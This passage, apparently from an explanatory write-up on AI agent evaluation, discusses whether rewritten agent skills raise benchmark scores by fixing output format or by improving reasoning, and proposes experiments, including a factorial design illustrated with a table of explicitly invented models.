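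The main comparison covers one model, and the software detected warnings by searching for keywords. The planning and review prompts share some vocabulary with a few groups of tasks, so they could have prompted the model to use those keywords. When Chen and Arifuzzaman excluded those groups, the share of traps that Haiku reported still rose by at least 12.5 percentage points.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

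A direct test would apply the repair-only helper to a large set of failed runs, with rules fixed in advance and no access to the right answers. Suppose a model passes 40 tasks out of 100 with the original skill and 60 with a rewritten one. If repairs alone rescue 18 of the 60 failures, and these are mostly the tasks the rewrite rescued, the rewrite probably worked by fixing form. If repairs rescue only three, most of the gain came from something else. Applying the same helper to a strong model's failures would be a sharper test of Chen and colleagues' view, since they would expect repairs to rescue a smaller share of those failures than of the weaker model's.

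Researchers could also test the effects of clearer presentation and added information separately. One version of a skill would present the original facts and steps more clearly and add nothing. Another would keep the original layout but include the facts, checks and formulas that a strong rewriting model would add. A reader who did not know the purpose of the experiment could list every instruction in each version to confirm that only the intended part had changed. Yu and colleagues came close to this when they varied a skill's level of detail while holding its content fixed. The best length differed from model to model, so such an experiment would need several layouts and several models.

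The most informative experiment would test the agent with no help, with help on form only, with help on reasoning only, and with both. Let *r* be the share of tasks on which the model's reasoning is sound and *d* the share on which it can deliver a result. If the two are independent, its score without help is *r* × *d*. Complete help with form raises *d* to 1, so the score becomes *r*, which is the quantity in dispute. Complete help with reasoning raises *r* to 1, so the score becomes *d*. The table shows two invented models.

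| Tasks passed (%) | Model with sound reasoning (*r* = 0.8, *d* = 0.5) | Model with weak reasoning (*r* = 0.5, *d* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 40 | 40 |
| Help with form only | 80 | 50 |
| Help with reasoning only | 50 | 80 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

A rewritten skill that gives both kinds of help would raise each model from 40% to 100%, so comparing the original and rewritten skills could not distinguish these models, which differ only in the two middle rows. Those rows can also be used to check the assumption that reasoning and delivery fail independently. If the score without help is clearly higher than the product of the two middle scores, the model's reasoning and delivery tend to fail on the same tasks.

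Help with form and help with reasoning are hard to keep separate in practice. For the March orders, help with form could be a machine with every package installed and a tool that takes a plain number and writes the JSON file. If the tool's documentation included a warning to leave the total row out of the average, it would help with reasoning too. Help with reasoning alone would be just that warning, added to the prompt in plain words. The warning makes the prompt longer, which can hurt a weaker model, so the other conditions should include an equally long passage of irrelevant text.
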